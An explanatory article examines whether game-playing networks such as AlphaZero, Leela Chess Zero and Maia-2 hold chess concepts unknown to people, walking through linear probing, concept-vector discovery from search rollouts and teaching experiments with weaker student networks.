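# Testing whether concepts found in game-playing AI lie outside human knowledge

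## What would it mean for a chess concept to lie outside human knowledge?

Chess engines, which are programs that pick chess moves, have moved further ahead of people ever since IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. DeepMind's AlphaZero, presented in 2017, began with the rules of chess and reached a superhuman level by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. The same method worked for shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. Because no person taught AlphaZero, some researchers think it holds chess ideas that people lack. Players would like to learn such ideas, but *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) points out that an engine's evaluation shows which move it prefers but not the idea behind the choice.

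Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, describe a position in which White's queen and rooks are ready to attack on the kingside, the right half of the board, close to a weakened Black king on f8. Most players would continue the attack with the rook capture Rxh5. AlphaZero instead plays Qc1, moving the queen back to White's first rank, and over the next several moves regroups other pieces towards the queenside, on the left. The plan is slow, takes pressure off Black's king and gives Black time to reorganise, but according to Schut and colleagues it is the only one that keeps White's advantage. The study's 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, adds that a grandmaster who analysed the position for a fixed time missed the plan and chose Rxh5, believing it was White's only way to equalise.

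AlphaZero may find a move that a grandmaster missed because it has an idea about when to abandon an attack that the grandmaster lacked, or because it looked at more continuations than a person can and found one that happened to work in that position. The move is the same in both cases, but an idea should carry over to other positions and a person could learn it, whereas a long calculation applies only to the position it was made for.

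### How AlphaZero picks a move

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network takes a position *s* and produces two outputs, (**p**, *v*) = *f*(*s*). The policy **p** gives a probability for each legal move. The value *v* estimates the result of the game, from −1 for a loss through 0 for a draw to +1 for a win.

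Before choosing a move, AlphaZero explores continuations with Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation starts from the position on the board and steps down a tree of possible moves. At every step it favours moves that the policy rates as likely, that have scored well so far and that it has rarely tried. The search then uses the value of the position at the end of the path to update the averages for the moves that led there. In match play, AlphaZero makes the move that the search visited most. A rollout is a single line of moves and positions through this tree. The main rollout after Qc1 runs to White's 44th move.

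Training starts from a network with random parameters. AlphaZero plays both sides of a game, with 800 simulations for each move, and then adjusts the network to reduce this error:

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

Here *z* is the actual result of the game, **π** holds the probabilities that the search assigned to the moves, and the last term penalizes large parameters θ. The first term pulls the value towards *z*. The middle term pulls the policy towards the moves that the search preferred, and it matters most for the question about Qc1. A move that the search finds by calculation early in training becomes one that the network later proposes without search, which looks a lot like knowledge.

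Training AlphaZero to play chess took 44 million games and nine hours on thousands of specialised chips. Silver and colleagues then played it against Stockfish 8, a leading conventional engine, in 100 games. AlphaZero won 28 and drew the rest.

Elo ratings turn results like these into a scale of playing strength. A player rated *D* points higher should score 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)) points per game, with half a point for a draw. Schut and colleagues compare two versions of AlphaZero rated 75 points apart. By this formula the stronger one should score about 0.61 per game, somewhat less than the 0.68 in their preprint. *PAWN* (2026) rates the original Stockfish at 2747 and Stockfish 18 at 3692, so the older program should win fewer than one game in a hundred. But because a rating depends only on results, two players can reach the same Elo with very different styles of play, and a high rating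 alone is no evidence of new ideas.

### Calculation, new reasoning and new ideas

Schut and colleagues distinguish three ways a machine can outplay people. It may have more computing power, reason in a new way using ideas people already have, or have ideas people lack.

Deep Blue is the standard example of a chess program that relied on computing power. It evaluated roughly 200 million positions per second, against an estimated 5 for Kasparov, according to *Learning to Plan via Supervised Contrastive Learning and Strategic Interpolation* (2025). Human designers determined how it judged each position, so it is hard to credit it with chess ideas of its own. AlphaZero is a less clear case. It searched about 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million and still did not lose a game, so its advantage over Stockfish came from choosing and judging positions better. But it still searched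 vastly more positions per second than a person can.

Some of AlphaZero's surprising moves do seem to depend on its computing advantage. In one position from the preprint by Schut and colleagues, AlphaZero plays Qa1, a queen move that looks risky because Black has threats against White's king. It works because of a tactical reply a couple of moves later, which the grandmaster found "quite hard to spot". Schut and colleagues attribute this difference between AlphaZero and the grandmaster to computing capacity.

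Qc1 looks more like new reasoning over a known idea. Every strong player knows about moving pieces from one wing to the other, but the grandmaster missed that this was the moment to do it, even though an attack seemed to be under way. Schut and colleagues speculate that AlphaZero changes plans more flexibly, while people in that position are primed to keep playing where their pieces already stand.

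They count both new reasoning and new ideas as "superhuman knowledge" and exclude only raw calculation. This makes their claim easier to support, since a concept can qualify even if every part of it is familiar, but it also makes the claim easy to misread. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) credits self-taught game programs with strategies that lack human precedent, which is a much stronger claim than that a program applies old ideas in unusual places.

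Calculation and knowledge are also hard to separate inside the network. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, tried to predict Stockfish's score for a position from the numbers inside AlphaZero's network. Among the largest errors, the prediction was too favourable to White in 12 cases, and in all of them White could capture Black's queen during an exchange. They hypothesise that the network looks a little way ahead before any search begins.

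Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that follows AlphaZero's method, provides stronger evidence. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, measured its network at about 2270 Elo with search switched off. They also confirmed earlier findings that the network represents future moves of the correct line and that these representations influence its choice, so a network can calculate ahead even without search.

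Strong play without search also does not guarantee that a network has learned general ideas. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) cites a network that plays ordinary chess at 2750 Elo without search but drops towards amateur level at Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back rank. Much of what that network learned seems tied to familiar positions.

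### Concepts as directions

Sandmann and colleagues also found thousands of puzzles in which a middle layer of Leela's network had the right move but the final output replaced it, usually with a quieter one. A network can therefore contain more than its moves show, which is one good reason to examine its internal layers.

A network processes a position in layers. Each layer takes the previous layer's list of numbers and computes a new list, called its activations for that position. In Schut and colleagues' numbering, AlphaZero's network has a shared body that ends at layer 19, then splits into a value branch (layers 20 to 22) and a policy branch (layers 23 and 24). Layer 19 has 16,384 activations, 256 for each square of the board.

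Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge, where "knowledge" means information that is useful for some task and "unit" means that it includes nothing irrelevant. Their example is a beak, since someone who knows what a beak is can use it to recognise birds. The definition leads to a practical test. If something is a concept, teaching it to another player, human or machine, should help that player with new problems.

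Some chess concepts are visible in a single position, such as whether a side still has both its bishops. Others appear only over a sequence of moves. The researchers compare the first kind to a car that is on the highway and the second to a car that is accelerating. They looked for concepts of the second kind because those can motivate a plan like the one that starts with Qc1.

The researchers represent each concept as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. Suppose a layer had only two activations, and one position produced (3, 1) and another (1, 3). A position's score along the direction (1, 0) is the sum of the products of the matching numbers, so the first position scores 3 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 3 and the second scores 1 × 1 + 3 × 0 = 1. If positions with an open file reliably scored higher than positions without one, the direction (1, 0) would represent open files in that layer. A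 concept vector in layer 19 works the same way but has 16,384 numbers. The researchers require concepts to be minimal, so their method for finding these vectors favours ones with many zeros.

There is a fair amount of evidence for representing concepts as directions. Linear probes, simple models that read a known concept from activations as a weighted sum, have worked on many kinds of network. Directions also suit the search for new concepts, because researchers can find one, pick out positions that fit it and teach from those positions without putting the idea into words. And because directions are mathematical objects, researchers can test whether those that occur in human games combine to produce a given concept vector.

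The method assumes that the network represents concepts linearly. Schut and colleagues call this a strong assumption and accept that they may overlook concepts stored in some other form. They also look for one concept per plan, although a plan may rest on several. If the method found nothing, that would not show that AlphaZero has no concepts that people could learn.

### Four meanings of "human knowledge"

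Schut and colleagues write H for what humans know, including the abilities that human concepts make possible, and M for the machine's equivalent. Some knowledge is in both, such as the worth of a queen, and some is only in H. In one drawn position, AlphaZero, playing Black, forced the draw at once. A grandmaster called this "practically definitely a wrong move", because a person would play on and hope that White slipped. The target of the research is M − H, the knowledge that only the machine has. The best-known candidate is move 37, which DeepMind's earlier program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol.

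DeepMind's researchers can measure at least part of M by examining AlphaZero's network. Nobody has a complete list of what chess players know, so any test has to use a stand-in for H. At least four stand-ins exist, and each test tried so far covers only some of them.

The games people have played could stand in for human knowledge, so that a concept lies outside it if it is absent from those games. A pattern has to be missing, since the absence of one exact position means very little. McGrath and colleagues estimate that six half-moves (a half-move is a move by one side) after a standard opening allow about a quarter of a billion lines. Schut and colleagues' spectral test therefore compares the span of activations from grandmaster games with the span from AlphaZero's own games. Even then, a database of games leaves out whatever players considered and rejected. A grandmaster may know a manoeuvre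 well and avoid it because it is slow or hard to handle with little time left.

A second possibility is to use a model that predicts human moves, such as Maia-2 for chess. *Matilda* (2026) uses one for Go, a network trained on human games that accounts for a player's rank and, for professionals, the year. If such a model gives a move almost no chance at any skill level, the move is surprising, and researchers can measure how surprising it is. But these models predict what people play, and people often choose a safe or practical move over the best one they know. A bad move can also be very surprising, so the test needs a separate check that the move is good.

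A third standard is the set of named ideas in chess theory, such as outposts, open files and king safety. Matching a concept vector to a named idea can show that the concept is familiar. The lack of a match is much weaker evidence that it is new, because players may share an idea that nobody has named. Schut and colleagues also point out that any description of a new concept in ordinary language will resemble old concepts, because the words already have established meanings. They describe the concept behind Qc1 as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", which would sound familiar even if the concept were new.

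Finally, researchers can give positions to the best players and see whether they find the machine's move. This comes closest to testing what people know, but a player may miss a move for several reasons, including lack of time, and may still recognise the idea behind it. In another position from the preprint, a grandmaster chose a bishop sacrifice over AlphaZero's quiet move f3. After reading the analysis, the grandmaster judged the conclusion "technically strong but again within [the] human perspective".

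## How much of what these networks learn did humans already know?

Some chess ideas are easy to look for inside a network because people have already written them as computer code. The usual tool is the linear probe. McGrath and colleagues probed AlphaZero for 209 such concepts. Researchers have since adapted the method to other chess networks, and similar work exists for Go.

### How a linear probe works

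Probing requires a concept that a computer can label. McGrath and colleagues treat a concept as any function that takes a position and returns a number. One of their functions returns 1 if the side to move has both its bishops and 0 otherwise. Another returns a score for mobility, which depends on how many squares a side's pieces attack. The researchers run the function on thousands of positions and record its output *c* for each. They also run the positions through AlphaZero's network and record the activations **z** at one layer.

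They then fit the probe, which predicts the label from a weighted sum of the activations:

*g*(**z**) = **w** · **z** + *b*

The fitting procedure looks for the weights **w** and the constant *b* that make this quantity as small as possible:

average of (*g*(**z**) − *c*)² + λ(‖**w**‖₁ + |*b*|)

The first term is the prediction error. The second penalizes the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushes most of the weights to zero. Without this penalty, a probe with 16,384 weights, one for each activation, could fit its training positions closely but fail on new ones. For a yes-or-no concept, an extra step turns the weighted sum into a probability. AlphaZero's own parameters stay fixed while the probe is trained.

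McGrath and colleagues score the probe on positions that were not used to train it. For numerical concepts, the score is *r*², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a probe that does no better than always guessing the average. For yes-or-no concepts, they test on equal numbers of yes and no positions and rescale the accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1.

They repeat this for each of the 20 layers in the network's shared body and for many checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training. This produces a grid of scores for each concept, showing where in the network and when in training the concept becomes readable.

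A high probe score needs a baseline, because some concepts can be read from almost any representation. For example, a probe can count pieces from the raw description of the board. McGrath and colleagues therefore also probed the network's input and an untrained network with random weights, and trained probes to predict random labels. If a concept is much easier to read from a trained layer than from the input or the untrained network, training made it more accessible.

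### What the probes found in AlphaZero

The positions came from 100,000 games picked at random from ChessBase, an archive of human games. After removing duplicates, McGrath and colleagues fitted each probe on up to 100,000 positions and, for numerical concepts, tested it on another 30,000. They took 93 concepts from the hand-coded evaluation function of Stockfish 8, an old version they chose because the book *Game Changer* had already compared it with AlphaZero. These concepts include scores for material (the value of the pieces), king safety and threats, with separate versions for each side and phase of the game. The researchers programmed the other 116 concepts themselves, including forks (one piece attacking two others), pins (a piece that cannot move without exposing its king) and many features of pawn structure.

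Probes recovered most concepts poorly for roughly the first 32,000 of a million training steps, and then their scores rose quickly. In the trained network, scores typically rose through the early layers and levelled off by about layer 10. From step 64,000 onwards, the probe for Stockfish 8's total score passed an *r*² of 0.75 after ten layers. AlphaZero had never seen a human game or a Stockfish evaluation, yet its activations contained most of the information in an evaluation that people had designed. A second training run, from different random starting weights, gave very similar scores across layers and training steps.

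McGrath and colleagues also checked whether human concepts could account for AlphaZero's value output. They first fitted a formula to predict the value using only the difference between the two sides' counts of each kind of piece. After 128,000 training steps, the formula's weights had settled close to the piece values that beginners learn. They then replaced the piece counts with six broader scores from Stockfish. Material and space started to matter after about 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility started to matter after 8,000 steps and gained most of their weight from 32,000 onwards.

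Probes predicted other concepts poorly. The number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a side's bishop scored low even at its best layer, and a few concepts scored close to zero at every layer. Many of the failures involved pawns. McGrath and colleagues suspect the penalty on weights is the cause, because there are more pawns on the board than any other kind of piece and a probe may need more weights to keep track of them.

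In well-trained networks, the linear probe scores for threats and for the difference in material peaked in an early layer and dropped sharply in later ones. The network may use these quantities as intermediate results and then discard them, or later layers may store them in a form that the probe cannot read.

### Why the remainder is not evidence of new ideas

A probe can only look for a concept that somebody has already defined, so any concept it finds is one that people and the network share. Whatever the probes miss in the network is not necessarily machine-only knowledge, M − H.

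A probe predicts a human concept from the network, so an *r*² of 0.75 leaves a quarter of the variation in Stockfish's score unexplained. That quarter is the part of the human concept that the probe failed to find in AlphaZero, so it is not evidence for or against AlphaZero having ideas that people lack.

A network can have a human concept even if the probe for it scores low. McGrath and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which some activations are high at the opponent's queen's square whenever the queen can be captured. Because of the penalty on weights, the probe might use only the squares where queens are captured most often and miss the other cases, although the network has all the information.

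The network may also store a concept in a way that a linear probe misses. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an example from the board game Othello. Researchers first used linear probes to read the contents of each square from a network's activations, but the probes made many errors. Non-linear probes, which can combine activations in more complicated ways, cut the error rate to as little as 1.7%. Later linear probes also worked. Someone who relied only on the first linear probes would have wrongly concluded that the network kept no record of the board.

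Some concepts also include a judgement. Stockfish's threats score, for example, depends on which threats exist and how much each one is worth. The probe for this score did poorly, but the probes for particular threats, such as whether a side can capture the queen, did well, so AlphaZero may detect the same threats and weigh them differently. A different weighting could be interesting, but it is far from a new concept.

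A high probe score shows only that a concept can be predicted from the network's activations. The network may represent something else that usually occurs with the concept, and even if it does represent the concept, it may not use it to choose moves.

Sandmann and colleagues found some evidence that a concept people wrote by hand corresponds to something that affects Leela Chess Zero's moves. They calculated how much each legal move would change a hand-written Stockfish 8 score, such as king safety, and averaged those changes using the move probabilities at each layer. Later layers put more weight on moves that protected Leela's king and reduced the opponent's threats. When the researchers adjusted the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 92.4% of a set of puzzles, up from 88.6%. Adjustments in random directions had much less effect. They think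 Leela probably also has features that do not match these hand-written concepts well.

### Looking without a list of concepts

Because probing would miss any concept not on their list, McGrath and colleagues also broke the activations down without labels. For each layer, they looked for 36 patterns, called factors, that could be added together in different amounts to approximate the activations at every square. They then drew each factor on the board to see which squares it marked.

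Some of the 720 factors were easy to interpret. One in the third layer seemed to count how many opposing pieces could move to each square. Most factors in the later layers remained unexplained. Some of those could be new ideas, but McGrath and colleagues list more ordinary explanations. They may have used the wrong number of factors, for instance, or a factor may make sense only in terms of earlier layers.

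Newer methods have explained more of what happens in late layers. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke Leela's computation into thousands of features of two kinds, only a few of which are active at a time. Three chess players rated features and individual neurons from 1 to 5 on how consistently they responded to the same kind of thing. The two kinds of feature averaged 4.15 and 3.73, and the neurons averaged 2.05.

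Lin and colleagues also wrote rules for a selection of features and measured how well the rules fitted. One feature marks the opponent's knights perfectly. When another, in layer 14, was active on a square, the network's preferred move would land there 99.2% of the time, and the feature picked out the landing square in 78.7% of cases. This supports one of McGrath and colleagues' explanations for the unexplained material in AlphaZero's late layers, that those layers are choosing a move. But this evidence comes from Leela, not AlphaZero, and Lin and colleagues chose which features to report, so their results do not show what share of Leela's features people would recognise.

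AlphaZero's opening moves can also be compared with human ones without a list of concepts. Chess has 20 legal first moves, and an untrained network rates them about equally, so the spread of its choices is about log₂ 20 = 4.32 bits. The spread would be 0 if the network always chose the same move. After a million training steps, the spread had fallen to 2.86 bits on average. Human choices became more varied, from 0.33 bits in games played between 1400 and 1800, when almost everyone moved the king's pawn two squares, to 1.87 at the end of the twentieth century. The early human figure rests on only 135 recorded games, and the AlphaZero figures include its time as a complete beginner.

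In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, White develops a bishop to b5 on the third move. Black's main replies are the traditional pawn move a6 and the Berlin defence, Nf6. Players long considered the Berlin slightly worse, until Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the study, made it popular at the top level. AlphaZero came to strongly prefer it early in training.

But only two of the four training runs came to prefer the Berlin, giving it 92.8% and 88.9% of the probability. The other two gave a6 89.2% and 85.8%. If McGrath and colleagues had looked at a single run, they could have mistaken an accident of training for a discovery about chess. The probe results varied much less between runs than the opening preferences did. A test of novelty would therefore be stronger if the same concept turned up in several independently trained networks.

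Kramnik also studied games between checkpoints before seeing the other results. He thought that between steps 16,000 and 32,000 AlphaZero mainly learned what pieces are worth, and that between 32,000 and 64,000 it improved most at king safety. By step 128,000 it was much better at telling which attacks would succeed. He could describe all of these changes in familiar terms. But they cover only about the first eighth of training, and unfamiliar ideas seem more likely in the later refinements.

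### Familiar concepts in unfamiliar positions

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* tests whether a network's concepts hold up in Chess960, where memorised openings are useless but ideas such as outposts still apply. The network has 270 million parameters and learned from Stockfish's evaluations, rather than through self-play like AlphaZero or by imitating people.

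The study took six concepts from a collection of 1,500 standard chess positions that experts had labelled by theme. It also assembled 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each concept, labelled by players rated above 2200. It used three kinds of probe at layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 of the 18-layer network: a sparse concept vector, an ordinary linear classifier, and a small neural network that read the activations for the whole position at once.

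The concept vectors did best. The table gives their accuracy after the researchers fitted them on standard chess only. Guessing would score about 50%.

| Concept | Standard chess | Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% |
| Advancing the f, g or h pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% |
| Advancing the a, b or c pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% |
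| Centre control | 77.2% | 72.9% |

Across all three kinds of probe, the loss ranges from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points and averages about 7.6. The average is smaller than the 10–20% given in the paper's abstract. The researchers conclude that the network relies more on memorised patterns than on abstract concepts.

The drop on Chess960 positions could also come from the probes. A probe fitted on standard positions may learn features that usually accompany an outpost in standard chess, and these may be missing in Chess960 even if the network recognises the outpost. Fitting the probes on Chess960 positions alone did not consistently help, but it used only 40 examples per concept, which is very few for a layer with 1,024 activations.

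The researchers also found that a linear classifier detected concepts less accurately in deeper layers, falling from 70–85% in layers 2 to 5 to only 50–65% by layer 15. They describe this as a drift towards "alien" representations. Probes for threats and material in AlphaZero showed a similar decline, but there the network may have finished using the information. The network in this study also plays at about the level of a strong grandmaster, so the decline in human concepts is not a sign of superhuman knowledge.

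### Networks trained on human games

A network trained to predict human moves may capture ideas that players share but have never named, because anything that helps explain what people play can improve its predictions. *Chessformer* (2026) reports that many features inside Maia-3, a network of this kind, correspond to forks, pins and other familiar patterns, although nobody gave it those labels. Researchers could in principle check whether a concept from AlphaZero has a counterpart in such a network.

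Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) show in *Playing Dumb* why the comparison would be hard to interpret. They studied Maia-2, which takes the player's rating as an input. This input has 11 settings, from below 1100 to 2000 and above, so researchers can change the simulated skill without changing the network's parameters.

They probed for 172 yes-or-no concepts that a program can label from the current board. Of these, 128 ask whether a piece on a particular square has more attackers than defenders. The others include forks, pins, open files and threats to the king, and most are modelled on concepts in the AlphaZero study. For each concept, they collected up to 5,000 positions with it and 5,000 without, and fitted separate probes for each skill setting and each of the network's two main processing blocks.

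The probes averaged 96.0% accuracy after the first block and 95.9% after the second. Accuracy typically varied by only 0.57 percentage points between skill settings. Probes fitted at the highest setting still scored about 93% on activations from the lowest one. The activations therefore contained nearly the same information about these concepts whether the network was simulating a beginner or a strong player, at least in a form that a linear probe could read.

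Maia-2's moves differed greatly between skill settings. Jiao and colleagues selected 1.15 million positions in which the model blunders at the lowest setting and finds the best move at higher ones. In the weakest rating band, below 1200, it chose the best move 14.4% of the time. They then retrained the final layer, which turns activations into moves and contains 8.2% of the parameters, separately for each of 71 concepts. Accuracy in the weakest band rose to 82.8%. It reached 80.0% when they retrained the layer using only activations from the highest setting.

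The retrained layers mostly did worse than the original on positions involving other concepts, so they had not become better at chess in general. Even at the lowest skill setting, Maia-2 already contained the information needed for the better move but did not use it because its task was to copy a weak player.

Maia-2 is an imperfect stand-in for human knowledge for two reasons. Players rated 1100 may not know a concept that is present in the network at the 1100 setting, because all the settings share parameters that also learned from much stronger players. Grandmasters may also know concepts that are absent at the top setting, which covers everyone rated 2000 or more, few of whom are grandmasters. A model trained only on grandmaster games would match their knowledge more closely, but there are far fewer of those games.

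The answer could also depend on which layers of the network researchers examine. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) switched off each of Maia-3's 128 attention heads in turn, at every rating from 700 to 2500 in steps of 100. Attention heads are the parts of the network that pass information between squares. For moves that fork the king and queen, the average depth of the heads that mattered rose at every step, by 0.52 to 0.88 layers in total in an eight-layer network. Quiet moves and blunders showed the same trend more weakly. A comparison between AlphaZero and a human-trained network would therefore have to cover several layers and skill settings.

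All 172 concepts in the Maia-2 study describe the board as it stands. Jiao and colleagues leave out planning over several moves and long-term judgement, because a program cannot label those from the current position alone. The plan that begins with AlphaZero's Qc1 is the kind of concept they leave out. Nobody has written a function that recognises it, so researchers cannot fit a probe for it and have to find it some other way.

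## How is a concept with no human name drawn out of AlphaZero?

Schut and colleagues look for ideas like the one behind Qc1 by using AlphaZero's choices instead of human labels. When AlphaZero searches a position, it settles on one line of play and rejects others. If a concept led to that choice, its direction in the network's activations should be stronger along the chosen line than along the rejected ones. The researchers look for directions that meet this condition, then discard those that fail further tests.

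### From a preference to a vector

The search tree for a position contains a chosen rollout, the line that AlphaZero considers best, and rejected rollouts that the search rated lower or visited less. The researchers run every position in both kinds of line through the network and record the activations at one layer. Let **z**ₜ⁺ be the activations *t* half-moves into the chosen rollout, and **z**ₜ⁻ the activations at the same depth in a rejected one. The concept vector **v** is the solution to this problem:

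minimise ‖**v**‖₁ such that **v** · **z**ₜ⁺ ≥ **v** · **z**ₜ⁻ for every *t* ≤ *T*

*T* is the length of the rollouts. The L1 norm, ‖**v**‖₁, is the same sum of absolute values that McGrath and colleagues penalised in their probes, and keeping it small helps meet the requirement that a concept be minimal. The problem is convex, so any locally best solution is also the best overall. Schut and colleagues solved it with cvxpy, a Python library for convex optimisation.

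A vector of zeros solves the formula as printed. It scores 0 on every position, so it meets all the constraints, and it has the smallest possible norm. A working version needs some kind of margin. In the example below, the chosen rollout has to score at least 1 point higher at each depth. The layer has three activations, and the rollouts are two half-moves long.

| Depth | Chosen rollout | Rejected rollout | Difference |
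|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | (2, 1, −1) |
| 2 | (5, 0, 2) | (1, 1, 2) | (4, −1, 0) |

The vector (⅓, ⅓, 0) meets both constraints because it scores the chosen rollout 1 point higher at each depth. Its norm is ⅔. The vector (½, 0, 0) also meets them, with gaps of 1 and 2, and its norm is only ½. No vector that meets the constraints has a smaller norm, because the largest difference at depth 1 is 2, and a norm below ½ would make the gap there less than 1. The solver therefore returns (½, 0, 0), which uses only one of the three activations.

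AlphaZero may also choose a plan to avoid something, such as losing a piece, which chess players call prophylactic play. For these plans the researchers reverse the inequality, so that the concept has to be weaker along the chosen rollout. Suppose the third activation is high when White's king is exposed, and is 0 and then 1 along the chosen rollout but 2 and then 4 along the rejected one. The vector (0, 0, ½) scores 0 and 0.5 on the chosen rollout and 1 and 2 on the rejected one, which satisfies the reversed constraints.

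But the vector (0, 0, −½) meets the original constraints on the same rollouts and has the same norm. Reversing the inequality only flips the sign of the answer. The mathematics does not determine whether AlphaZero was seeking a safe king or avoiding an exposed one, so the person interpreting the vector has to supply that distinction.

Many solutions could fit a single pair of rollouts by accident. Schut and colleagues reduce that number by adding rejected rollouts that branch off later, after AlphaZero has played part of its plan. They generally stop branching five half-moves before the end so that each comparison has some depth. Their preprint gives rollout lengths of 5 and 10. At length 5, every rejected rollout starts from the original position. At length 10, rejected rollouts can branch at six points, and one from each point gives the solver 45 comparisons to satisfy. When a concept matters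 only to the side making the plan, they use every second position, which roughly halves the number of comparisons.

Even 45 constraints are so few for a vector with 16,384 numbers that some vector will almost always satisfy them, whether or not there is an idea behind the plan. Finding one is therefore not evidence of a concept. The evidence for any particular vector has to come from whether it works on other positions.

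### Which positions to search

The researchers wanted plans that AlphaZero learned late, which they assumed would be more complex. They compared two versions of AlphaZero 75 Elo points apart, the weaker one being a checkpoint from training step 512,000. From 1,308 AlphaZero games that began from standard openings, they kept the 3,974 positions where the two versions' policies preferred different moves.

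Selecting concepts from late in training is a sensible way to avoid the basics, because McGrath and colleagues' probes could detect most human concepts long before step 512,000. But AlphaZero does not learn chess in the order that people did, as its early preference for the Berlin defence in some training runs showed, so an idea it learns late could be one that every grandmaster knows. Schut and colleagues say that late-training selection makes the concepts complex, but acknowledge that it does not ensure they are new to people.

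Two versions can also disagree when both moves are equally good. There may then be no reason for the choice, and a vector fitted to it would be noise. The researchers guard against this by dropping rejected rollouts that are too close in quality to the chosen one. Their preprint requires a gap of 0.20 in value "and/or" 10% in visits, so it is unclear whether a rollout has to pass both thresholds. A value gap of 0.20 is worth a tenth of a point per game.

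The thresholds set a minimum difference but no maximum. A rejected rollout in which White loses a rook would pass easily, and the resulting vector might represent only having an extra rook. As Schut and colleagues acknowledge, the method will therefore find many familiar concepts along with any new ones. They also expect some vectors to apply to only one position.

They searched for vectors in layers 19 and 23, where activations from AlphaZero's games varied in more independent directions than activations from human games.

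### Trying the method on known concepts

The researchers first tested the method on concepts that people had labelled. With labels, the constraints can compare positions that contain the concept with positions that do not, so no search is necessary. The researchers measured success by the share of constraints that still held on examples the solver had not seen.

The results varied by layer and by concept set. Concepts from Stockfish's evaluation function did worse than the others, and some of them scored between 0.0 and 0.4. If each comparison counts separately, a random direction would satisfy about half the comparisons, so the vectors for those concepts did worse than chance. McGrath and colleagues' probes had also predicted some Stockfish scores poorly. The method can evidently miss a concept even when people know exactly what to look for.

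It did better on the Strategic Test Suite, the themed collection that the Chess960 study also used. About ten examples from the suite were enough to find a good vector, which matters because nobody can supply thousands of labelled examples of an unnamed concept.

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* adapts the method to a different network, which provides an independent test. On standard chess, its concept vectors were about 4 to 7 percentage points more accurate than an ordinary linear classifier. Part of that advantage may come from an easier task. The formula for the concept vector has no threshold for deciding whether a single position contains the concept, so it can only be used to compare which of two positions has more of it.

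The researchers replaced the strict constraints with a penalty for each pair of positions in the wrong order:

λ‖**v**‖₁ + average of max(0, **v** · **r**⁻ − **v** · **r**⁺)

Here **r**⁺ and **r**⁻ are the activations for a position with the concept and one without it. This formula has the same flaw as the original, because a vector of zeros brings it to 0, its lowest possible value. The vectors did far better than chance, so the software did not return zeros. The training presumably stopped before reaching the minimum or included a step that the formula omits.

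A vector can separate two sets of positions without influencing the network's moves. Schut and colleagues therefore also amplified their vectors by adding more of a concept's direction to the activations while the network processed a position. If the network relies on that direction, its play should change in a way that fits the concept.

Lin and colleagues ran the opposite experiment on Leela Chess Zero, removing features one at a time and measuring how much the probability of each move changed. In one of their positions, White can checkmate immediately with Qxh7+. Leela gave that move a probability of only 28.8%, behind the pawn capture fxg7+ at 35.8% and slightly ahead of Qxd7 at 26.1%. They traced the low probability to features that give too much weight to what White's g2 pawn has to defend. A feature can therefore affect the network's moves and look unfamiliar to people but still be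 a mistake, so a candidate concept also has to prove useful.

### Can a weaker network learn it?

Schut and colleagues define a concept as knowledge that helps someone with new problems, so their main filter is a teaching experiment. The teacher is AlphaZero, and the student is a copy of AlphaZero from earlier in its training.

The researchers collect example positions, called prototypes, for each candidate vector. They run the tree search on many positions and keep those where the chosen rollout scores at least as high on the vector as a rejected one at every depth. A meaningless vector would pass by luck in about one in 32 positions if the five comparisons in a short rollout were independent, but lucky matches should be more common because successive positions in a rollout are very similar. The researchers then split the prototypes at random into a training set and a test set.

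The student should know how to play chess but not know the concept. The researchers measure its knowledge of the concept by how often its top move in the test positions matches the teacher's. They choose the latest checkpoint that matches in less than 20% of positions.

Training adjusts the student's policy π_s to match the teacher's policy π_t on the training prototypes. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, added up over those positions:

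KL(π_t, π_s) = Σ π_t(*a*) log(π_t(*a*) / π_s(*a*)), summed over the legal moves *a*

Suppose a position has two reasonable moves. The teacher gives Qc1 a probability of 0.8 and Rxh5 0.2, while the student gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Using natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.8 × log 8 + 0.2 × log 0.22, or about 1.36. If training brings the student to 0.5 for each move, the divergence falls to about 0.19. The student learns from the teacher's whole distribution, not just its top move. But it is never given the concept vector or the search, so it can learn the idea only from the moves.

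A weak player will improve after seeing almost any set of good moves. To separate this general improvement from learning the concept, the researchers trained a second student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, also filtered for meaningful plans. They tested both students on the concept's prototypes and on random positions.

The published results use a student from training step 16,000. Students that learned from prototypes improved much more than students that learned from random positions. The preprint describes training for five epochs (passes through the training set), but the published curves run longer. After 50 epochs on a small set of prototypes, the student reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary self-play.

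However, students taught from prototypes also improved more on random positions than students trained on random positions, which makes the result harder to interpret. The prototypes may be better teaching material in general, perhaps because they come from positions with a clearer lesson, and the concept itself may explain only part of the improvement. Comparing each concept's prototypes with those of other concepts would help. If students learned the most from a concept's own prototypes, the vector would have to be picking out something specific.

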